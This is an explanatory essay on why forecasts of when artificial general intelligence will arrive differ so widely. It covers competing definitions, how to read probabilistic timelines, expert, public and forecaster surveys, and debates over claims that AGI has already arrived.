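# How close is artificial general intelligence? Why experts and the public disagree, and how personal yardsticks shape the answer

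## What is being predicted, and who is predicting it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work, unlike a program that does one thing well, such as playing chess. Definitions vary in how wide the range has to be and which people the AI has to match. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades, and a few people think it already has.

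Public statements in the second half of 2026 showed that spread. In August Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, predicted that AGI would arrive in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. On 3 September Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT), launched a model called GPT-6 Astra and welcomed reporters to "the AGI era", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. In November, just after Elon Musk announced the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond the human level, Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, mocked the idea that machines had overtaken people. He replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in 20 hours of practice, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between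 Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*. LeCun gave no date for AGI in that exchange, but *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) had reported in July that he thinks large language models, the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots, are a dead end.

All three men have worked on AI for years and were looking at much the same technology, so ignorance is unlikely to explain why their predictions differed. They differed partly because the men were not all predicting the same thing.

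### Where the term came from

AI research set out in the 1950s to build machines that think. Progress was slow, and the field did much better with programs for single tasks, which came to be called "narrow AI". By the 1990s the original ambition had become slightly embarrassing. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who kept pursuing it, recalls in an interview with Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that someone who talked about real thinking machines was seen as "a nutcase".

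Goertzel did more than anyone to spread the new name, though he did not invent it. Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, set out its origin and his reasons for preferring it to the older "strong AI". In about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which he knew would annoy people, so he emailed friends for something better. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but liked the alternatives less. Some years afterwards he learned that Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in a 1997 article on future technology and its risks. (Even the book's date is unsettled: Goertzel gives 2005, while IBM, in an explainer on AGI, gives 2007.)

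Goertzel saw two drawbacks in "strong AI". It implied that everyone else's work was weak, which seemed rude to people such as the builders of Deep Blue, a strong chess program. The philosopher John Searle had also already used the phrase for a thesis about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "General" had the advantage of recalling the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests try to measure. Goertzel, the new term's chief promoter, also acknowledged its weaknesses, including the vagueness that people complain about today. He wrote that no real intelligence is ever totally general and that nobody has a fully clear idea of what intelligence is; Legg and a colleague had collected more than 70 definitions of it.

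The two editors' loose definition of AGI, quoted by TRT World, is mostly about learning and does not mention jobs or economic output. It describes an AGI as a system that has some understanding and control of itself, solves varied problems in varied settings, and learns to solve problems that were unknown when its makers built it.

The definition that made the term famous comes from OpenAI's Charter, the company's statement of its mission, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* quotes this definition alongside the company's latest test results. The measure of AGI had moved from what a machine can learn to what paid work it can do. The term also appeared in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, under which the arrival of AGI would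 have changed what the two companies owed each other. The philosopher Nick Bostrom joked to TRT World that, for practical purposes, AGI was whatever level of intelligence OpenAI chose for ending its obligations.

That clause has since lost its force. At the September launch, Brockman told reporters that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Siegler thinks it has become a marketing term. The popular meaning has also become more demanding. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who say AGI now mean superintelligence or are asking whether the machine is conscious. Somebody who reads in an article that AGI is two years away may therefore imagine a quick learner, a replacement for office staff, a mind far above our own, or a machine with feelings,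 and the writer often doesn't specify which.

### How to read a timeline

In this field, a "timeline" is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. The most useful timelines give probabilities over a range of years, because a single date doesn't show how sure the forecaster is.

A forecaster might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2028, 50% by 2035 and 80% by 2060. Her median date is 2035, the year by which she thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. The remaining 20% covers arrival after 2060 or never. One journalist could accurately report that she thinks AGI is possible by 2028, and another that she thinks it may be decades away. The two reports would look like a disagreement between experts, even though both describe the same forecast.

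Her forecast is also hard to test. If 2028 passes without AGI, that won't show she was wrong, because she thought that outcome 90% likely. AGI will arrive only once, and a single outcome is little evidence of a forecaster's skill. It takes many forecasts to show whether the things she calls 10% likely happen about a tenth of the time.

"Median" has a second use that is easy to confuse with this one. A group's median is the middle answer when all its members' answers are put in order. A group median of 2040 could mean that nearly everyone said something close to 2040, or that one camp said 2030, another said 2080, and someone in between said 2040. If a survey publishes only the median, readers can't tell which is the case.

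Many published dates are conditional forecasts, which apply only if some condition is met. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI progress, expects a system that can take over AI research to arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", as quoted by thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*. If governments or companies deliberately slow progress substantially, the forecast no longer applies, so a later arrival would not prove it wrong.

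Surveys often use a different condition, asking for a date on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100. This can make someone who doubts AGI will arrive by then appear to expect it. Suppose she gives AGI only a 40% chance of arriving before 2100. Her median date, assuming it does arrive, is the year by which she gives it a 20% chance (half of 40%), which might be 2060. Quoted without the condition, she "expects AGI in 2060", even though she thinks it probably won't arrive before 2100.

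### When it exists, when people use it, when life changes

Even a careful forecast with a clear definition can leave open which event it dates. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, separate three. At some point a system with the capability exists, most likely inside the company that made it. Later, people build it into products and everyday work. Later again, its effects show up in productivity, employment or national security. (Language models drafted most of the report's text and the RAND staff checked it, which is a reason for care with its details, though the distinction itself is easy enough to judge on its merits.)

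Computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will exist, while economists usually forecast its effects. The RAND report points out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major impact on labor until 2045 can both be right.

People disagree about how long the gaps between these events will be. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector lagged by two to four decades. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming the same for AI, since software spreads almost instantly over the internet and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. A capable enough system might also help with its own rollout. The ChatGPT figure is good evidence that people can get a new system quickly, but weaker evidence that society changes quickly, because factories also had electric motors long before their productivity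 rose much.

So far AI has followed roughly this order. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, its closest rival, together passed $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026. Todd also reports no large effect on GDP or employment, as Todd and most other forecasters had expected. Someone who judges AI by sales will therefore form a quite different impression of the same year from someone who judges it by the unemployment rate.

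People who worry about losing control of AI watch for other moments. thezvi lists several, including when AI has taken over AI research and when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Those moments could come before most people have used the system, or heard of it. A forecast of economic change would come too late to help people worried about losing control, though it may be the only forecast that matters to a ministry planning job retraining.

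### Who is answering

Four groups come up again and again in this argument, and each sees a different part of the picture.

Members of the public know what AI does on their phones and in their workplaces. A payroll clerk can judge better than anyone at an AI lab whether software has changed payroll work. This experience is evidence of how AI is used and how it affects society, but it is poor evidence of what AI can already do. Companies test their strongest models privately before selling them, and a person who tried a chatbot once and gave up knows only how that chatbot performed that day.

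AI researchers know how the systems work and where they fail. Surveys of researchers usually go to people who have published at the main conferences, many of whom have no access to unreleased models either. Understanding AI systems is also a different skill from predicting when AGI will arrive, and nobody has a track record on AGI. Sarma and colleagues add that rewording a question can move researchers' answers by many years, and that people who are optimistic about a field may be more likely to join it. They also cite an older finding that forecasters tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they are asked, though it comes from a small set of predictions.

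Superforecasters are people with a strong measured record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on politics and world events. Forecasting platforms are another source of predictions; Metaculus, for example, pools estimates from anyone who wants to take part. Both can show how often they were right on short, well-specified questions, but it is unclear how far that skill carries over to something without precedent. In one tournament on threats to human survival, superforecasters and specialists debated for months and still disagreed substantially about AI. Platforms must also write resolution criteria, the exact conditions under which a question counts as settled. A condition that anyone can check tends to be narrower than what people mean by AGI, and so easier to meet, which Sarma and colleagues think makes the platforms' dates earlier.

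Company leaders see new models months before anyone else and watch their own staff work with them, but they also sell the models. Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the subject more seriously, according to Tom's Guide. The outside commentators who argue with company leaders are generally more independent but have less access. Commercial interests can also favour later dates. LeCun left Meta for AMI, a startup built around "world models", which are systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves. AMI would benefit greatly if language models turned out to be a dead end.

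The recent record gives some reason to take the leaders' forecasts seriously, even though they have products to sell. Todd compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to eighteen. Todd is not neutral, since he had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he says his own forecasts were too slow as well. His comparison also rests mainly on test scores and revenue over a short period. Correctly predicting next year's mathematics benchmark is some evidence of good judgment about AGI, but it doesn't show whether the trend will continue or whether the tests measure what matters.

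These people's answers fall into four groups. Some say that AGI is already here, because existing models can attempt almost any mental task, even if they do some of them badly. Others say it is a few years away, because progress has been fast and they expect the remaining gaps to close. A third group expects to wait a decade or more, because they think that current methods lack something essential or that real work is much harder to automate than tests suggest. The rest decline to name a year because they think the term is too vague.

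## What the public, experts and forecasters say about the date

Surveyors seldom ask people which of these four answers they favour. They ask for a year, or for the chance of AGI by a given year, then reduce hundreds or thousands of replies to one date. In 2026 a reader could find dates of 2028, 2032, 2042 and 2050, all accurately reported from different groups' answers. Much of the difference between these dates comes from what the surveyors asked and whom they reached.

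### The expert panel: 2050, if it happens this century

The 2050 figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a report on the eighth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Every month the institute surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. In this wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them about AGI.

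Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they expected this, assuming it happens. To count as AGI, a commercially available system has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It has to do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

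The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree on this before 2100. Assuming that it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047. The years 2039 and 2065 show how unsure a typical expert is. They are not the answers of the most and least optimistic experts, and some experts will have answered well outside that range.

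This definition is demanding. It covers *every* non-physical occupation, so AI could meet the standard in all but one and still fall short of AGI for years. A model that a company hasn't released doesn't count. But the human standard is fixed at 2025 performance, so it doesn't become harder to meet if workers improve with AI's help.

A footnote to the same report gives a second definition, in which the AGI date is the first year a commercial system outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This threshold is harder to meet in that the system must beat the best person instead of a very good one, but easier in that "the vast majority" of tasks could leave out a whole occupation and the footnote sets no limit on cost. The institute doesn't reconcile the two definitions, but the main text sets out its criteria in full and presents them as the definition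 behind the question, so it makes sense to read the dates against those. I would not put much weight on small differences between this date and one from another survey.

The headline year also needs some arithmetic. An 80% chance before 2100, with half of that chance falling by 2050, gives:

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

These figures imply a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% sometime between 2050 and 2065. An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 62.5% (0.50 divided by 0.80), which is halfway between the 50% the experts gave for 2050 and the 75% they gave for 2065. If the conditional chance grows evenly over those fifteen years, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057 or 2058. The superforecasters' figures imply a 40% chance by 2047.

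The result is rough because the two medians come from separate questions, and the expert in the middle on one may be far from the middle on the other. A proper calculation would work out each expert's unconditional date and then take the median of those dates. But it is still safe to say that, without the condition, the experts' date is later than 2050.

The panelists were also predicting when a majority of them would vote that the technology had arrived. Experts can take a while to agree that something has happened, especially when some of them have said for years that it wouldn't. A panelist who expects the technology in 2045, followed by five years of disagreement, would correctly answer 2050.

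### Researchers put a harder target earlier

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports the latest survey, which the researchers answered in December 2024. The dates below come from a 2026 article in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*.

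| Survey round | Respondents | Year by which researchers gave a 50% chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

The surveyors say high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents assume that science continues undisrupted, which is a milder condition than LEAP's. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 round, also reports a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 in the researchers' combined forecast.

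*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that the surveyors asked another part of the sample when machines would be able to take over every *occupation*, which they call full automation of labor. The December 2024 answer was 2098, 56 years later than the 2042 answer for every task, and according to Portfolio the surveyors aren't sure why the gap exists. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. This explanation seems doubtful, because the question was when occupations *could* be automated.

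HLMI looks harder to achieve than LEAP's AGI. It covers every task, apparently including physical ones, and the machine has to be cheaper than a person, whereas LEAP's definition allows it to cost five times as much. Yet the researchers' date is eight years earlier than the LEAP experts' conditional date and about fifteen years earlier than the unconditional one worked out above. If both groups had read the definitions closely and agreed about the technology, the researchers' date would be the later one.

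Several things could explain this gap, and the published figures can't separate them. The LEAP panel includes economists and policy researchers, who may think differently about AI from people who build it. Its question also can't be resolved until a vote is held. Finally, the wording effect that Sarma and colleagues describe can reach ten to fifteen years, which would be enough to explain the gap by itself.

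The 2042 date was published in September 2026, but it came from answers that were already 21 months old. The researchers' date had moved by twelve years between the two previous rounds, which were only fourteen months apart, so 2042 may no longer be the date the same people would give. LEAP's experts answered almost a year and a half after the researchers did.

Forecasting platforms use narrower criteria and give even earlier dates. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus showed forecasts of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the "first general AI system" (about 1,900). The gap of about four years shows how much the exact criteria matter. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts of this kind have shortened from about 50 years to about five, even where the criteria include robotics.

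### Who chooses to answer

For the December 2024 round, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at any of five major conferences or in one leading journal. It received 2,052 replies, about one in ten, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues used to select participants. The sample therefore probably underrepresents the people who have seen the newest models.

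A survey with a low response rate can still be reliable if the people who reply think like those who don't. After the 2023 round, the surveyors found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates. This check is useful, but it only covers groups that the surveyors could identify without a reply, and they couldn't group non-respondents by their views on AGI. Researchers who find the question silly may well delete the email, as may those who are too busy trying to build AGI.

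In the online discussion *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one critic doubted that so many people could all be experts. A defender replied that "expert" here meant someone who publishes in machine learning, and that the 15% response rate in 2023 did not seriously undermine the survey's conclusions. The defender also said that very few respondents had thought at length about AI's long-term effects. I think this is a fair defence of the survey and a good reason not to treat 2047 or 2042 as a considered professional judgment. Grace is more favourable in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, arguing that people underrate the survey's methods because of misunderstandings.

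The best evidence that the choice of respondents matters comes from a group that answered an almost identical question. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes 421 people who joined a forecasting survey, most of them after seeing it on X or in the newsletter of its organiser, AI Digest. The survey defined HLMI the same way, as AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of these forecasters expected it by 2030, and 90% by 2040.

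Since they were predicting AI progress in 2025, they presumably answered at about the same time as AI Impacts' December 2024 sample. The typical forecaster therefore gave a date about twelve years earlier than conference researchers did, on nearly the same wording. Almost three-quarters of the group claimed professional or academic experience in AI, although four in five of those had five years or less. Some had serious forecasting credentials. But people who follow a newsletter about AI progress and volunteer to predict more of it probably expect a good deal of progress.

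A small 2026 survey produced even earlier dates. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The survey defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Of the respondents, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. Only 3.9% thought it impossible.

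The finding that two-thirds of AI researchers think AGI is here or will be within five years has limits, since 22.3% of 103 is only 23 people. Anyone who had contributed to an AI paper, even an unreviewed preprint, could qualify as a researcher. The definition of AGI is also much easier to meet than that of HLMI, because a machine doesn't have to do everything or outperform everyone.

More than half of the same respondents (52.4%) said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, which seems at odds with the early dates many of them gave. Two-thirds chose five years or less, so the two groups overlap, and at least 18% of respondents must have given both answers. These people may expect a breakthrough very soon, think one has recently happened, or have answered each question quickly without checking it against the other.

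### How far members of a group agree

A survey date such as 2047 can hide opposing camps, as a group median can, although surveyors calculate it differently. *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of a survey report by the AI policy research centre GovAI, describes the method AI Impacts' 2016 team used. Each respondent supplied three points, such as a 10% chance by one year and a 50% chance by another. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's points to show how the probability of HLMI rises over time, then averaged the curves. The headline date is the year the average curve crosses 50%.

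Suppose that half the researchers give a 90% chance of HLMI by 2047 and the other half give 10%. The average is 50%, so the survey reports 2047, even though no respondent gave a 50% chance by that year. The real answers aren't so neatly split, but AI Impacts said of the 2023 round that "individuals disagreed a lot" on both the task question and the occupation question.

A group's forecasts can be uncertain because each person is unsure and because people disagree with one another. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute's white paper on the panel's first waves, found that each source accounted for about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts. Disagreement alone would mean that most of the experts were sure of themselves and badly wrong, while individual uncertainty alone would mean that any one of them could represent the group. Because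 both are present, quoting a single expert leaves out about half of the uncertainty, and the reader can't tell how that expert's view compares with the others'.

The LEAP experts' uncertainty is wider than their 26-year range of 2039 to 2065 suggests, because that range covers only the middle half of the probability and assumes that AGI will arrive.

### The public: early in 2018, late in 2026

In 2018 the American public expected human-level machines much sooner than researchers did. GovAI asked 2,000 people how likely such machines were within 10, 20 and 50 years. It defined them as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person at each, including asking the subtle common-sense questions a travel agent would ask. The median respondent gave a 54% chance by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068.

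When the team averaged the public's answers in the same way as the researchers', the 50% date was 2026, earlier than in either of two expert surveys. Researchers in the 2016 survey had said 2061. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports that an earlier expert survey, from 2012 and 2013, put the 50% date between 2040 and 2050.

Members of the public also disagreed with one another. A quarter of respondents gave 30% or less for 2028, and another quarter gave 70% or more. Respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering were slightly more cautious, with a median of 50% for 2028 and 73% for 2068, although there were only 195 of them. A median so close to 50% is also a little suspect, because people with no idea often choose a number near the middle. But that can't explain the whole result, since the same people gave 88% for the longest period.

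GovAI considered whether the difference in definitions might explain the gap, because the researchers' definition required machines to beat all humans at all tasks. It thought not, because the gap seemed too large and a pilot survey in July 2017 had given similar results (44% by 2027) with what GovAI calls the researchers' own definition. The second reason doesn't hold up, because the pilot wording GovAI quotes describes systems "with the intelligence of an average human being", a much lower standard than beating all humans at all tasks.

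A study by Toby Walsh, which GovAI cites, gives better support. The median AI expert gave a 50% chance by 2061, and the median reader of a news article about AI gave the same chance by 2039. So the public probably expected faster progress than researchers did at the time, though by less than the 35 years between 2026 and 2061.

By 2026 the public seemed to expect slower AI progress than experts and superforecasters did. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. In LEAP's spring wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked all three groups when a system would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

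The institute had already reported in *Introducing LEAP*, its launch post for the panel, that experts expected much faster progress than the public and differed little from superforecasters. In the 2026 wave, the public also expected AI to matter less by 2040 than experts did. The public's average forecast was 7.25 and the experts' was 8.06, on a ten-point scale of technological importance where electricity is an 8.

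The public's forecasts are hard to reconcile. The public expected AI to manage 3-hour tasks by the end of 2026, again at 80% success, close to the experts' 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' 3.5. If it expects AI to take from then until 2037 to reach 8 hours, which is about 1.4 doublings, it expects the time horizon to double about once every seven years. Yet its 3-hour forecast assumed a doubling within 2026, from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

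I doubt that many people believe in such a sudden slowdown. More likely, respondents based their answer to the near question on the current figure, and read the far question as asking when AI would do a full day's work, for which 2037 feels like a sensible answer. Medians from two separate questions can also combine into a view that no single person holds.

The two surveys differ too much to show that the public and the experts have swapped places since 2018. The 2018 question covered almost all economically relevant tasks, while the 2026 question covered software tasks on one particular test. Respondents gave probabilities for fixed years in 2018 and a date in 2026. "Experts" meant authors at AI conferences in one comparison, and a panel that includes economists and policy researchers in the other. The institute's report on the spring wave also doesn't give a public date for AGI itself,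 which would have been the obvious figure to compare.

A general dislike of AI doesn't explain the change either, because the public was more pessimistic than the experts in both surveys but gave early dates in the first and late dates in the second. In 2018, more Americans expected human-level machines to do harm than good. In 2026, only 42% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts.

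Researchers' 50% date for HLMI moved from 2061 in the 2016 round to 2042 in the 2024 round. That shift alone would have narrowed the old gap considerably but not reversed it, because a public that still said 2026 would be giving the earlier date. For a reversal, the public must also have pushed its own date back by many years, and finding that out would require asking the 2018 question again.

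## The view that AGI is already here

More than a fifth of the AI researchers in the Cybernews survey said that AGI already exists. The writers who have defended this view at length accept that AI still makes mistakes and has gaps, but argue that a mind can be general without being good at everything.

### Range and skill

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and the Stanford computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023, when ChatGPT was about a year old, that AGI had already arrived. They compared language models with earlier AI programs. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, dealt only with bacterial infections, and Deep Blue only played chess. Even programs that handled several tasks could do only the ones their engineers had planned for. A language model will attempt a new task without further training if a user describes it in ordinary words or gives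 a few worked examples. Researchers call this in-context learning.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig counted in-context learning as one of five ways in which the models were general. The other four were the models' range of topics, tasks and languages, and their ability to work with images and sound as well as text. In-context learning was especially important to the argument because it extended the models' range from anything in their training text to anything a user could describe.

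Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expected people to look back on the models of 2023 as they now look back on ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by today's standards, but it counts as the first general-purpose electronic computer because people could program it for many kinds of calculation. They acknowledged that the models of 2023 invented court cases and got simple sums wrong, but argued that fixing every flaw, including the ones people share, would take a superintelligence.

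In his 2026 interview with Musser, Agüera y Arcas developed the point by comparing a pocket calculator, which is far better than any person at arithmetic but does nothing else, with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but already general. He thinks the generality came from the training task. To predict the next word of any text, a model has to learn grammar and a good deal about the world, so a system that masters language gains much broader abilities too. Musser points out that language and other abilities can be separate in people, since someone who loses the ability to speak through brain damage may still do mathematics or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clear division between language and reasoning.

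The 2023 essay doesn't fully separate range from skill, though the distinction is useful. It describes the models as performing "competently" at nearly any information task people can do, if someone can put the task and its answer into words and measure the result. Competence is a level of skill, and the essay doesn't specify that level. A system that gets simple sums wrong isn't competent at arithmetic by most people's standards. The condition also excludes a lot of paid mental work, such as calming an angry client, where success is hard to measure.

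Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of language models, replied within about a week in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023). He compared the claim with an apparent belief in the 1960s that researchers could solve computer vision in a summer. His more substantial objection is that these models often fail when a task differs from what they were trained on. In an October 2025 talk reported by R&D World, he described models that couldn't label the parts of an elephant or that drew five hands when asked for three.

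Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would accept this as a fair kind of objection, because a better model could overcome it. They reject objections to how a system is built, such as the claim that real intelligence has to manipulate explicit symbols. They argue that a machine's construction is irrelevant if it passes a well-designed test, and that anyone still unsatisfied should design a better test.

### A standard that people can pass

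Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks went further in the journal *Nature* in February 2026, arguing that if individual people have general intelligence, so do current language models. The four are academics at the University of California San Diego, and their fields include philosophy, linguistics and machine learning. They started from a common definition, which Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes: a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do".

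Their main argument is that a test of general intelligence can't be right if every individual human would fail it. Critics point to a model's mistakes, or to subjects it handles badly, but every person makes mistakes and knows little about most subjects, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. Chen and his colleagues add that a mind doesn't have to work like a human brain, or surpass one, to be generally intelligent.

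People can't look inside one another's heads, so they judge intelligence by what others say and do. The four judge machines the same way and look for evidence at three levels of difficulty, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the university. The first level is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second, the expert level, is gold-medal performance in academic olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is making revolutionary scientific discoveries. The four think the best models have reached the expert level, and that few people ever go beyond it.

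There is direct evidence, at least for conversation. In a Turing test, judges exchange text messages with a person and a machine, then decide which is which. Another San Diego team reported in March 2025 that judges picked the model GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, much more often than they picked the real people.

The *Nature* piece answers most objections by pointing to people with the same limitation. It compares the facts that models invent to people's false memories. In response to the objection that models have no bodies, it cites the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. Models also need far more examples than a child does, but a chess master who took ten years to reach a given standard plays as well as one who took a year.

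Several readers of Daily Nous, a philosophy news site, found these answers too quick. Daniel Story noticed that the starting definition is based on tasks humans can do. If some of those tasks involve moving around and handling objects, it is hardly biased to ask a machine to do them too.

Tim Maudlin imagined an enormous table that listed a suitable reply to every possible message. It could carry on any conversation, yet nobody would call it intelligent. He concluded that the way a system produces its answers is relevant evidence. Maudlin accepts that nobody could build such a table, but the example shows that good output can't be the definition of intelligence. The objection matters less to someone who only wants to know what work a machine can do, which is what the LEAP and AI Impacts surveys asked about.

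The fairness argument answers anyone who demands perfection, but it doesn't establish which failures are acceptable. A lawyer's inability to read an X-ray shows little about her general ability, because she was never taught to do it. A model's failure at something nearly every adult can do is more worrying. The comparison also credits models with a breadth of knowledge found only across many people, while excusing their gaps as it would one person's. No single person has expert knowledge of as many subjects as a leading model, and few experts make the elementary mistakes that models have made. Whether a model matches "a human" therefore depends heavily on which human and which tasks are chosen.

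### What Brockman and Huang claimed

By September 2026, the claim had spread from essays to a product launch. At OpenAI's press briefing for GPT-6 Astra, Greg Brockman said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) noted that OpenAI's official launch posts listed test scores and didn't mention AGI.

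Brockman was less definite about the model in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise, but he said it hadn't happened that way. When the interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that never stops learning, Brockman replied that what matters is whether a system can learn from its user and adapt, however engineers achieve it. He added that models that simply write notes to themselves had already gone further than he thought reasonable to expect.

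In the spring he had put himself at "70 to 80% there", R&D World reported. He expected AGI within a couple of years and described it as AI that could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer, though its abilities would still be uneven. He acknowledged that models at the time still struggled with some very basic tasks that people can do.

These remarks suggest what Brockman has in mind, but he doesn't specify how well a system must do, or compared with whom. The Next Web reports that he was using OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans", but doesn't quote him saying it. That phrase wouldn't settle much either. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked which humans it refers to, what the AI has to be smarter at, and with what tools.

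Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the claim without qualification. "AGI has arrived," he wrote on X on 6 September, congratulating OpenAI on Astra. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town the birthplace of AGI. Huang added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that another 400,000 were coming. Nvidia had also invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web. Huang may be right, but he had a strong commercial reason to make the claim and offered no definition of AGI that anyone could check.

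In the spring of that year, Huang had already told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had been achieved. He meant that an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) could create an app that went viral, was briefly worth a billion dollars and then faded. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. His standard was much lower than the LEAP panel's definition, which would include running a large company. Huang didn't say in September whether he was still using the viral-app standard.

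Marcus answered within hours that Huang had provided "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* agreed that the post was closer to marketing than measurement, but argued that critics set the standard too high. The consultancy thinks that several of the ten achievements Marcus asks for in a bet about AGI would take a superintelligence. The complaint has some force, and Chen and his colleagues had made the same argument in February. But it doesn't support Huang's claim, because he gave no standard for judging whether AGI has arrived.

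### What Astra's results support

The launch came with better evidence than the slogans. ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's test, puts an AI agent into unfamiliar environments without telling it what to do, so the agent has to explore, work out the goal and plan its actions. Compared with most exams, this is a more direct test of the 2023 claim that these systems can handle tasks they weren't trained for.

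AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) explains that ARC Prize gave Astra two scores, each using a different "harness", the software that connects a model to the test. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which doesn't depend on who made the model, and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

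The lower score is better for comparing models from different companies. But the higher score is reasonable to use here, because calling something AGI is a claim about the whole system, and a person solving a puzzle also remembers what she was thinking a moment ago. The 37-point gap shows how much Astra's performance depends on remembering its earlier reasoning.

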